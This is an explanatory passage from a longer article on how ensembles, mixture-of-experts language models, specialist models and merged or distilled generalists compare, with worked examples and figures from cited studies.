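Abe and colleagues accepted that ensembles do better on unfamiliar data than their individual members. But a more accurate network also tends to do better on unfamiliar data, so the fair comparison is with a single network that is equally accurate on familiar data. If, for example, an ensemble and a single network both get 90% of ordinary photographs right and 70% of blurred ones, the ensemble has no special resistance to blur. They found that ensembles followed this pattern, and that diversity among the members did not meaningfully improve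 an ensemble's estimates of its own uncertainty on unfamiliar data.

The result removes one reason to prefer ensembles, but a lower cost can still justify choosing one. Abe and colleagues asked which system is preferable when both are equally accurate, but a buyer also wants to know which is cheaper to train and run. If five small networks reach the required accuracy at a lower cost than one large network, they are still the better purchase.

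### When data run short

A developer with plenty of computing power but a fixed amount of text can go over the text more often or build a larger model, but either may lead to over-fitting. Another option is to train several models on the same text and average their predictions.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared the loss at which each of these options would level off for small language models if computing power were unlimited. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Ensembles would level off at a lower loss than a single model that kept growing, even when the single model had settings designed to prevent over-fitting.

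The best method with unlimited computing power may not be the best one on an ordinary budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a budget of B pays for either one model B times as large as a small one or an ensemble of B small models. The single model's loss is 3.4 + 0.4/B and the ensemble's is 3.3 + 0.5/√B:

| Budget | Loss of one model | Loss of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
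| 4 | 3.50 | 3.55 |
| 16 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.35 |

The ensemble has the lower limit, but the single large model is better at a budget of 4. A researcher's recommendation would therefore depend on whether they compared the two only at that budget or only at their limits.

The finding also depends on the shortage of text. A developer who can still obtain new text can use the extra computing power to train a larger model on more data, which adds information that averaging cannot supply. Ensembles become more attractive as useful new text runs out.

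### Turning an ensemble back into one model

An ensemble of language models takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation can avoid most of that computation. The developer trains a new model (the student) to imitate the ensemble (the teacher), then runs only the student.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* used ensembles of models with 300 million parameters each as teachers. They produced a large amount of text without any prompt, and the student learned from it. Since computing power was not the limit, the researchers generated fresh text instead of letting the student see the same teacher text twice. In one method, the members averaged their predictions for each token to write a text together. In the other, each member wrote its own texts. Students did better with texts by individual members.

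A student might improve just from training on more text. To control for this, the researchers also trained a student on text from a single model of its own size, and it reached a loss of 3.43. Only a loss below that can be due to the ensemble teacher. On this test, a small student kept most of the ensemble's advantage.

The Netflix winners had tried something similar. Töscher and colleagues added predicted ratings with an error of 0.8736 to the training data of one of their models. That model's error was 0.8856, compared with 0.8993 for a model of the same type trained only on real ratings, although the two also had different settings. The predicted ratings covered the same customers and films as the quiz set, so the model could partly copy those predictions. The gain might have been smaller for other films.

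If distillation can put most of what an ensemble has learned into one small model, several models are useful for learning it, but people can then use a single model. Human teams can't transfer their members' combined knowledge to one person in this way.

### Choosing one answer instead of averaging

Some answers can't usefully be averaged. Each visual puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, for example, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Averaging two different answers usually produces a third grid that is wrong, so an ensemble has to choose one of the answers its members propose.

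*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes an independent researcher's system that held the highest verified score on this benchmark in early February 2026. The system tries each puzzle separately as text, as an image and as a programming problem, which produces varied candidate answers. A language model then reads the reasoning behind all the candidates together and picks an answer. The system solved 72.9% of the puzzles in a partly private set, compared with 54.2% for the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro.

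The judge replaces the majority vote that many ensembles use. Suppose ten attempts produce the same wrong grid four times, the correct grid twice and four other grids once each. A vote would choose the wrong grid. A judge can notice that the reasoning behind it doesn't explain one of the examples, and choose the correct grid instead. Land reports that his system reliably recovered correct minority answers. This method suits puzzles with worked examples, because anyone who proposes a rule can test it on the examples. Groups of people also tend to beat their best member on tasks where they can check the answer.

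Variety mattered here, as it did in the Netflix Prize. Land found that giving the models detailed templates to follow, or having them refine their answers repeatedly, made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score. Both techniques are commonly used to improve a single answer, but an ensemble has fewer chances to find the right one if they guide all its members towards the same idea.

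The 18.7-point lead does not come from a comparison at equal budgets. Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, and the scores don't show how well a single model would have done with the same budget for longer reasoning or more attempts. A commercial service described as a "single model" may also generate several answers and show the user only the one it selects, which would make the comparison one between two ensembles.

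## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is a single language model containing sub-networks, called experts, that developers train together. It runs only a few experts for each token, whereas an ensemble runs all its members on every question.

Robert Jacobs and colleagues published the mixture-of-experts idea in 1991 as "adaptive mixtures of local experts". In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues designed the modern sparse version, which leaves most experts unused for any given token, so a language model can have many more parameters without much more computation.

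### One token in one layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them.

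Take a layer with eight experts, two of which run for each token. The router multiplies the token's numbers by a set of learned weights to get a score for each expert. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities:

| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 6% | not run |
| 2 | −1.0 | 2% | not run |
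| 3 | 2.1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10% | not run |
| 5 | −0.3 | 5% | not run |
| 6 | 1.0 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 7 | −0.7 | 3% | not run |
| 8 | 0.2 | 7% | not run |

Experts 3 and 6 have the highest probabilities, so only they run. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the layer rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the weights in the last column. The layer then multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results. If the first number is 4 in expert 3's output and 8 in expert 6's, the first number in the layer's output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. The next layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to a different pair.

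Training adjusts the router and the experts at the same time. Without some correction, it tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained, because an expert that runs often also learns more, which makes it a better choice next time. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use:

penalty = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If the eight experts in the layer are used equally, each f is 1/4 and each P is 1/8, so the penalty is 2. If experts 3 and 6 took every token, with an average probability of 1/2 each, the penalty would be 8. Li and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.001 before adding it to the loss, so predicting the text remains the main aim. The penalty depends only on how much work each expert gets, not on what kind of work it is.

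### How much computation the design saves

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure the saving. They define efficiency leverage as

efficiency leverage = compute a dense model needs / compute a mixture needs

where both models reach the same loss. If a dense model needs 600 units of training compute and a mixture needs 200, the leverage is 3.

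A fair comparison has to train each kind of model in the way that makes good use of its computing budget. Tian and colleagues found that, for the same budget, mixtures do best with less computation per token and more training text than dense models. At 10²⁰ operations, their fitted formulas give about a third less computation per token and about 50% more text. Aidan Clark and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, and concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixtures fades as models grow. According to Tian and colleagues, using the same amount of data probably left the mixtures undertrained.

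Leverage depended most on the activation ratio, the share of a layer's experts that run for each token. Tian and colleagues kept the computation per token fixed and added experts, which lowered the ratio from 100% to 0.8%. At every compute budget, a lower ratio gave a lower loss.

Tian and colleagues varied granularity, which measures how finely the layer is divided into experts. They define it as twice the length of the token's list of numbers, divided by the width of an expert. As they went from 64 experts to 512, shrinking each one in proportion, the loss first fell and then rose, with the best results at a granularity of around 12. Fewer, larger experts did better when the router balanced the work poorly. Leverage also grew with the total training budget.

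One formula combines the three influences:

efficiency leverage = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ(log G)²)

C is the training compute, G is the granularity and Â is approximately the activation ratio plus 0.0163. The constants fitted to the experiments are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

For a budget of 10²² operations, an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, Â is 0.0473. If the logarithm of C is to base 10 and that of G to base 2, the exponent is 1.230 − 1.674 − 0.419 + 0.215 = −0.648. Raising 0.0473 to this power gives 7.2, in line with the paper's prediction of more than seven. Changing only the activation ratio gives:

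| Activation ratio | Experts for each one that runs | Efficiency leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8 | 3.6 |
| 6.25% | 16 | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 32 | 7.2 |
| 1.6% | 64 | 9.3 |
| 0.8% | 128 | 11.2 |

Each row has twice as many experts as the one above, but the gain from doubling shrinks from 46% the first time to 20% the last. At this budget, the formula never gives a leverage above about 14.5, however many experts the model has. Barret Zoph and colleagues also found in 2022 that gains diminish significantly beyond 256 experts.

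### A test against a dense model

The experiments behind the formula used budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so its prediction for 10²² was an extrapolation. To test it, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. In each mixture layer, the router chose 12 of 384 experts, and one additional expert always ran.

| | Mixture | Dense model |
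|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Average benchmark score | 45.5 | 44.0 |

The two models' final losses differed by about 0.01, although the mixture used less than a seventh of the compute. The dense model learned faster at first, so a shorter test would have favoured it. The models also differed much more on some tasks than their averages suggest. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the dense model scored 48.0 and the mixture 35.7, while on the programming test HumanEval-Plus the mixture led 51.8 to 35.4. This comparison of one pair of models supports the formula for one design at one budget, but it doesn't show that a mixture can replace a dense model on every task.

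The mixture needs far less computation for each token than the dense model, but it needs more memory. Any expert might be needed for the next token, so the computer has to keep all of them available. At two bytes per parameter, the mixture takes up 35 gigabytes and the dense model 12. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold only the dense model. A company with enough memory to serve thousands of users has more to gain from the mixture.

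Tian and colleagues count only theoretical operations, so their leverage excludes memory and the time it takes to move data between chips. They cite a 2025 study by Jan Ludziejewski and colleagues that found mixtures can outperform dense models even when memory or the total number of parameters is limited. Developers may also be able to remove part of a finished mixture. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, removed a quarter of the neurons, the small units that make up each expert. Six models kept 91 to 98% of their original performance on average.

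### Constants and exponents

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives a theoretical upper limit on a mixture's error. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the limit is

N^(−s) + N/n + L × ℓ × k × log(eM/k)/n

N is the number of active parameters, n is the number of training examples and s depends on how complicated the data are. As the active network grows, the first term shrinks because a larger network can fit finer patterns, and the second term grows because a larger network needs more examples. The third term accounts for the many ways a router could assign tokens to experts, and depends on the number of layers L, the text length ℓ, the number of experts M and the number of experts that run, k.

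M appears only in the third term, inside a logarithm. If four experts run at a time, going from 16 experts to 64 raises the logarithm from 2.4 to 3.8. The exponents are the same as for a dense network with N parameters, so as far as this guarantee goes, adding experts can change a model's error at a given size but not how quickly the error falls as the active network grows.

A better constant can be very valuable even if the exponent stays the same. If the leverage were seven at every budget, developers could cut their training compute by six-sevenths. But the formula from Tian and colleagues implies that the exponent also improves slightly. For the design with a leverage of 7.2, it predicts that leverage grows roughly as C^0.1, or about 60% for every hundredfold increase in the budget. If a dense model's loss falls as C^(−b), the mixture's loss then falls as C^(−1.1b).

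This doesn't contradict the theory, which sets only an upper limit on error, so real models can do better. In Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own experiments with small models, the loss rose with the complexity of the routing, as the theory suggests, when there were up to eight experts for each one that ran. With more experts the pattern reversed, and going from 16 experts to 64, with four running, lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the improvement to specialisation, which the theory leaves out.

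### Do experts have subjects?

Despite their name, the experts are sub-networks that nobody assigns to subjects such as medicine or law, and the router can divide tokens among them in ways that make little sense to people. "Mixtral of Experts" (2024), the paper describing an early open mixture-of-experts model, reported no obvious pattern linking experts to topics.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated that analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, four of which process each token. They compared 16 subsets of the Pile, a large collection of text from different kinds of sources. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from a subset by that subset's share of the whole collection. A ratio of 1 means the expert has no preference for the subset. If a subset makes up 5% of the collection, an expert that receives tokens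 only from that subset has a ratio of 20. In early, middle and late layers, the ratios clustered tightly around 1.

The subsets are broad, so experts might still specialise in something narrower. Lasy and colleagues checked this using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal numbers into thousands of features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as the names of diseases. They took the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run and sorted descriptions of them into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model.

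Experts have more coherent roles than chance would produce, but they also cover many unrelated things. One expert, for example, responded to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be efficient. A text about cooking rarely contains C code, so the two topics can share an expert without interfering with each other.

The penalty for uneven use may also keep experts from specialising by subject. If a training batch is mostly medical text and the penalty applies to that batch alone, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study that supports this explanation, in which balancing the work over a much larger batch led to more specialisation.

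### Narrow tasks and mixed experts

Other researchers describe experts as more coherent. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, not in subjects. For each expert, they collected the passages in which it changed the model's internal numbers most, and asked a language model to describe the expert's job in a sentence. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completed chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine", and a third handled the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

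They then gave a second language model each expert's description and asked it to pick out the matching passages. Most experts scored above 0.8 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the right passages without picking many wrong ones. In another test, they wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts. On the sentences written for it, an expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. It didn't run at all in 80% of cases when the sentences were meant for other experts.

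Lasy and colleagues tested the same way of writing descriptions under stricter conditions, and it scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own method, which lists many features for each expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. The scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable, because answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67 in the first test, where half of the passages were correct, but 0.26 in the second, where only 15% were.

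The choice of passages may explain much of the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues looked at passages where an expert had its greatest effect, while Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on a wider range of the tokens it handled. An expert could have its greatest effect when closing brackets but mostly process other kinds of tokens. If so, a short description of its most obvious function would be accurate but seriously incomplete.

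Zhou and colleagues found clearer signs of specialization by subject when they looked at individual neurons. They gave six models nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with some subjects in more than one format. They split each group's documents in half. For each half, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the output, taking into account the weight the router gave each neuron's expert.

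The two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while different groups shared 15 to 24%. Random selections would have shared about 6%. The models therefore use partly different neurons for different material. The selected neurons also depended on format, since those for multiple-choice questions and those for ordinary text overlapped by only about 35% on average, even when the content or language was similar.

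These neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also processed other kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues looked separately at neurons selected for only one group, which made up 28 to 40% of a group's neurons on average. Between 13 and 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of these single-group neurons. Those experts' combined share of the tokens was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher when the text came from their own group.

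This preference is stronger than in the Pile test, but the two studies used different models and kinds of text. Chinese and computer code, for instance, may be easier for a router to separate than two collections of English prose. Both findings are compatible with experts that process more of some kinds of text but still handle a wide mixture.

### Training experts to differ

If experts do not specialise much by themselves, developers can push them to. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled their training text by subject and added a second penalty, which was larger when the router used similar experts for different subjects. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematics, using either those three labels or 49 narrower ones:

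| Total parameters | Standard training | Three labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The numbers are average scores on seven benchmarks. Training with 49 labels helped at every model size and hardly slowed training or use. Li and colleagues also say larger models benefit more, but the gains of 0.78, 0.67 and 1.06 points support this only weakly, since the smallest model gained more than the middle one. The benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%, so even the best model was not far above chance.

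Li and colleagues tested whether the experts had become harder to replace by shuffling the router's weights, one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. Predictions got worse in every model, including the standard one, so its experts were not interchangeable either. The damage was mostly greater in the models trained with labels, especially in a few layers. Making the experts differ by subject therefore seems to help, but the gain of about one point is small compared with the computation saved by running only a few experts at a time.

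### One network or a committee?

There is some evidence that certain experts matter more than others for a given job. Lasy and colleagues cite one study in which removing half of a model's experts left most of its ability to write code intact, and another in which disabling a few experts switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on and off. These results do not show that these experts do nothing else.

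Even an expert with a single subject would not be a specialist in the sense that a doctor is, because it cannot answer a question alone. It processes one token at a time in one layer and relies on attention and the other layers for everything else. In gpt-oss-20b, each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four experts, so what the model can do for a token depends on the combination as much as on any one expert.

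Unlike the members of a committee, the experts are also trained jointly. They and the router adapt to one another while learning from the same text, so no expert is trained to be useful by itself. An ensemble averages the answers of whole models, whose errors can cancel, but the experts don't produce separate answers to average.

The success of mixture-of-experts models is good evidence for using a large, jointly trained network sparsely. This division of labour is useful because the model can store far more than it needs for any one token and run only the relevant part. The models' success is only weak evidence for a committee of independent specialists, because the dense models they are compared with are also jointly trained. Training specialists separately and merging them afterwards would be a more direct test.

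## Specialist models against general models

A specialist should at least beat a generalist at its own subject. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models in programming contests. The oldest, o1, is a general model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI turned it into a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school pupils attempt six hard problems. The third model, o3, is a later general model.

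To make o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

- The system split each problem into its separately scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part.
- It wrote 256 random test inputs for each part and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
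- A scoring formula, which the engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads, ranked the groups. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

OpenAI dropped nearly all of this with o3. The model received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points with 50 submissions per problem |
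|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

Codeforces is a contest website whose ratings work much like those in chess. A lead of 510 points means o3 should finish ahead of the full o1-ioi system about 95% of the time. A gold medal at the olympiad required about 360 of 600 points.

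Specialisation did raise o1's rating by 541 points, of which 134 came from extra training and 407 from the selection procedure. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal, so it had already written good enough programs but could not identify them. o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow, simple program that tried every possibility and comparing the results with those of its faster program.

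OpenAI says it trained o3 with "significantly greater compute resources than o1" but gives no ratio. It also tested o3 on the olympiad problems after the event, although it checked that they were not in the training data. The comparison therefore shows a newer and more expensive generalist overtaking an older specialist. It doesn't show which would win on the same budget, or whether o3 would have scored even higher with o1-ioi's selection procedure.

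Such procedures have remained useful. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The system also generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and took turns submitting from them. Engineers can apply a procedure like this to each new model, so it may outlast the model it was built for. But it can't be used on every task. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 realistic programming projects, provides no public tests, so a system couldn't use them to choose between programs.

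### Medicine, proteins and chess

Medicine followed a similar pattern. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4, a general model, but they needed an elaborate procedure that found similar worked examples for each question and put several answers to a vote. In 2024 they found that o1-preview, a newer general model, scored even higher without the procedure. The exam questions state the relevant facts about a patient, which a doctor would have to find, so the scores are weak evidence of which model would give better care.

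In an earlier example from finance, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a mixture of financial and ordinary text in 2023, and GPT-4 beat it on several financial tests the same year. The likely reason in both fields is that general models had already been trained on large amounts of medical and financial text, so the specialist models had only a small advantage in knowledge, which a larger training budget could overcome.

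Protein structures are harder for a general language model to predict because neither the data nor the output is ordinary text. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts where each atom lies in space. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because parts of a protein that change together during evolution often touch. It learned from more than 100,000 structures measured in laboratories. A chatbot can run such a program, but the specialist still makes the prediction. Breadth has still helped within biology. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA and small molecules, and it predicted how drug-like molecules attach to proteins more accurately than programs designed for that one job.

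In chess, specialist programs have the advantage of fast search. An engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions per second, while a language model that reasons in words can consider only a few. In an exhibition tournament in August 2025, one general language model forfeited its games because it couldn't produce legal moves. Newer models may play much better, but they would also have to compete on cost, because a free engine on a phone already plays better than any human.

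### Joining separately trained specialists

Developers can also train specialists separately and then combine them. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this in Branch-Train-MiX (2024). They copied a general model and trained each copy on one subject. They then used the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and averaged the remaining parts, such as attention. Finally, they trained the combined model, including its new router, on all the subjects.

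That last step is impossible if, for example, a hospital and a newspaper can't share their data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids it. Each data owner receives the same public model and trains a new expert alongside it, changing only that expert and a list of numbers that represents the expert's subject. The router uses these lists to choose between experts, so adding or removing an expert also means adding or deleting its list. Because every new expert is trained to work with the same frozen public model, the experts can also work with one another.

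Shi and colleagues first tested the method with a public expert and three specialists, in mathematics, code and educational text:

| Model | Average on all tests | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Jointly trained, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
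| Jointly trained, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The joined model beat every specialist on average, partly because the specialists had lost much of the public model's ability outside their subjects. In a larger version with eight experts, the joined model beat the specialists in news and scientific papers on their own subjects, but lost to those in mathematics, poetry and code. Shi and colleagues say the joined model matched or surpassed the specialists where the specialists performed well, but their figures support this for only two of these five subjects.

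Whether separate training beats joint training depends on whether the comparison holds compute or data equal. FlexOlmo, which combines separately trained experts, scored 1.5 points higher than joint training at equal compute and 3.7 points lower at equal data. In another test, with a stronger public model, it scored 52.8 against 49.8 for a single network trained with the same compute, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer each question.

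*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to later training, in which models learn to follow instructions and receive rewards for correct answers. Keeping all the shared parts frozen no longer worked. A specialist in using software tools scored 20.3 with them frozen and 46.4 when training could also change the parts that read and write tokens. Morrison and colleagues therefore let some shared parts change, averaged them across the specialists and trained only the router on a small sample of every subject.

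| Subject | Specialist | Merged model | One network retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

The merged model stayed within a point of each specialist. Over seven categories it averaged 49.1, against 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX and 50.5 for the retrained network, whose lead over the merged model came almost entirely from code. But the merged model scored 38.7 for chat, down from 48.9 in the model that Morrison and colleagues started with. It also took more computation to run, because it needed four of its five experts for every token to stay near its full score, while the retrained network was the size of the original model.

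The specialists also benefited from general training. One trained only on mathematical instructions scored 33.6 in mathematics, while one also trained on general instructions scored 41.9.

Merging saves compute mainly when a developer adds subjects over time. Suppose training on each subject takes one unit of compute. A developer who adds ten subjects one by one, and retrains on all of them each time, uses 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. Training ten separate specialists uses about 10 units, plus a little for the router. If all ten datasets are ready at the start, joint training also uses about 10 units, so merging no longer saves compute.

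### Distilling specialists into a generalist

Several laboratories now train specialists that customers never use. They start with copies of one general model, improve each copy at a different subject, and then distil what the copies have learned into a single model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes specialists in six areas, including mathematics, programming and searching the web. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning and then produced training examples for the final model. The paper reports that models trained on these examples performed "only marginally below" the specialists and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap, but its account of the method gives no figures for either claim.

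The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student model that only copies finished examples never sees how a specialist would continue from the student's own mistakes. Learner drivers would have the same problem if they only watched an instructor who never drifted out of the lane.

On-policy distillation lets the student drive. The student writes an answer, and at each token a specialist supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

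mismatch = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the specialist's. If there are only two possible tokens and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, a student that gives each 50% has a mismatch of 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, the mismatch falls to 0.04. For its next model, DeepSeek replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method and used more than ten specialists, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Solar Open 2 learned from twelve specialists, each supervising only the questions in its own area.

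The Chinese company Xiaomi published a measured gap. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with the best teacher on 12 benchmarks. On five of them, the best "teacher" was the student's own earlier version, so only the other seven compare it with a separate teacher:

| Task | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
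| Mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Customer service (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

On six of the seven, the student finished within a point of its teacher or ahead. On web research it gained only about a third of the available improvement, which contradicts the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area. The student's creative writing score also fell by 3.9 points from its earlier level. Even so, the student has nearly all the measured skill of several specialists in mathematics, programming and customer service, and users need to run only that one model.

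It is less clear whether on-policy distillation is the best way to combine specialists. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which training a model to copy finished examples, with careful tuning, did equally well, and averaging the models' parameters recovered most of the gains. Morrison and colleagues got much worse results from averaging. Their averaged model scored 6.5 overall when the specialists had first been trained on large collections of text in their subjects, and 36.9 without that stage. Averaging probably works only while the specialists remain similar to the model they all started from.

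Laboratories train the specialists separately because improving a model at one skill can make it worse at another, which Xiaomi's report calls a "see-saw" effect. Each specialist can then improve without damaging the others, but distillation has to resolve any conflicts between them. The specialists are therefore useful as a stage in building a generalist. They also depend on one, because they all start from the same broadly trained model.

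### Security, cost and built-in expertise

If a general model can match specialists, accuracy is little reason to keep them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favor specialists mainly for other reasons, especially security, because they argue that larger models are harder to protect. To hide what any one person's data contributed, developers add random noise to every parameter during training, so a model with more parameters needs more noise in total. Malicious examples are also easier to hide among the varied web pages a general model learns from than in a small, uniform collection.

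The argument about parameters concerns size more than breadth. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves note that a system with only one function, such as recommending content, can have trillions of parameters. A specialist tuned from a large general model also inherits that model's size and original training data. To gain the full benefit, a developer would have to train a small model on carefully checked text, but that model would lack the general training that helped the mathematics specialist.

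They base their case on other research about attacks and do not directly test specialists against general models. The merging experiments offer a little evidence, but it is mixed. Shi and colleagues tried to make models reproduce documents from the mathematics data, and succeeded with 1.6% of documents for the mathematics specialist and 0.7% for the merged model. In the experiments by Morrison and colleagues, training only on mathematical instructions lowered a model's safety score from 51.3 to 43.2, while training only on code or tool use raised it.

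The engineering argument is stronger. If a system has separate modules, engineers can test each one alone and give it only the access it needs. A translation module with no internet connection can't send a customer's documents to a stranger, even if an attacker controls it. FlexOlmo has a related advantage, since removing its news expert lowered its news score but hardly affected its performance on other tasks. However, a company can also run a general model offline. A specialist's narrow abilities add protection when attackers can reach the model through its normal use, for instance by asking a translation service to write malicious code.

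El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss a statistical argument against specialisation, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose ten laboratories each estimate a different quantity, and each estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If they work separately, their total expected error is 10. Now multiply every estimate x by

1 − 8/(sum of the ten squared estimates)

which moves the estimates towards zero. The total expected error is now below 10 whatever the true values are, and only 2 if they are all zero. The method works for any three or more quantities, even unrelated ones. But it guarantees an improvement only in the total, so the error for a particular quantity may grow. FlexOlmo's scores have a similar pattern, with a higher average than any specialist but a lower score than the code specialist on code.

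El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the argument leaves out the cost of computation and assumes that all the data are safe to combine. Cost can favour a specialist when a company asks the same kind of question often. Suppose, with invented prices, that a small specialist costs $200,000 to build and $0.001 per answer, while a general model costs $0.01 per answer. The specialist pays for itself after about 22 million answers. If the general model's price halves, the break-even point rises to 50 million. A company that expects cheaper general models next year therefore needs large, steady demand to justify building a specialist.

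The main objection to specialisation is the track record of general methods. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that use growing computing power for search and learning eventually beat systems built on human expertise. The olympiad result fits this well, because o3 learned its own way to check programs and no longer needed most of the engineers' procedure. Chess shows that a system can be narrow without relying on built-in expertise. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, which at the time judged positions by hand-written rules. Stockfish added a learned neural network in 2020 and still only plays chess. Sutton's argument therefore counts against hand-written expertise much more than against specialists that learn.

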